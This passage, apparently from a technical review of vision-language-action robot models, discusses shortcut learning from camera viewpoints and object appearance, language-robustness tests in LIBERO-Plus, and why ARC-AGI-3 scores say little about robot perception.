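where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset, measured in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the value is 1, so the viewpoint identifies the task completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the value falls to one third.

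Variety within each dataset helps because the model must use the instruction to choose among four tasks. But the model can still infer from the viewpoint which four are possible, unless the datasets share viewpoints or tasks. Even a million episodes can therefore leave a strong shortcut if each laboratory keeps its camera in a different fixed position. Xing and colleagues report that adding suitably altered copies of the demonstrations reduced the problem, for much the same reason that domain randomisation does.

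A robot can also learn to choose a movement from an object's appearance instead of from the instruction. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught a real robot to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards. The models π0.5 and OTTER performed both tasks almost perfectly, but failed when told to rotate the banana. A third model, which processed the object's location separately from the skill, could usually combine objects and skills in new ways. Its designers also hid one set of visual features during half of training so that the model couldn't rely on an object's appearance to choose the movement.

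This is a severe test, because the demonstrations always paired the carrot with the rotation. The failures still show that a model can learn what a banana is and what "rotate" means without using that knowledge to control a robot.

The language tests in LIBERO-Plus support the same conclusion. Rewording the instructions reduced success by only 25 points on average, but this may not reflect a good grasp of language, because OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well without instructions as with them on one group of tasks. When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, models tended to carry out the original task, and success fell nearly to zero.

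### Unfamiliar games for general-purpose models

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how general-purpose models cope with unfamiliar environments. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by playing.

A model's score on these games is weak evidence of how perception fails in robots. The games are turn-based and take place on a coarse grid of coloured cells, with no camera that could move or joystick that could lag. The score also doesn't separate perception from memory, exploration or reasoning. Showing the same games through a tilted camera, with a delay on the controls, would test perception and timing more directly.
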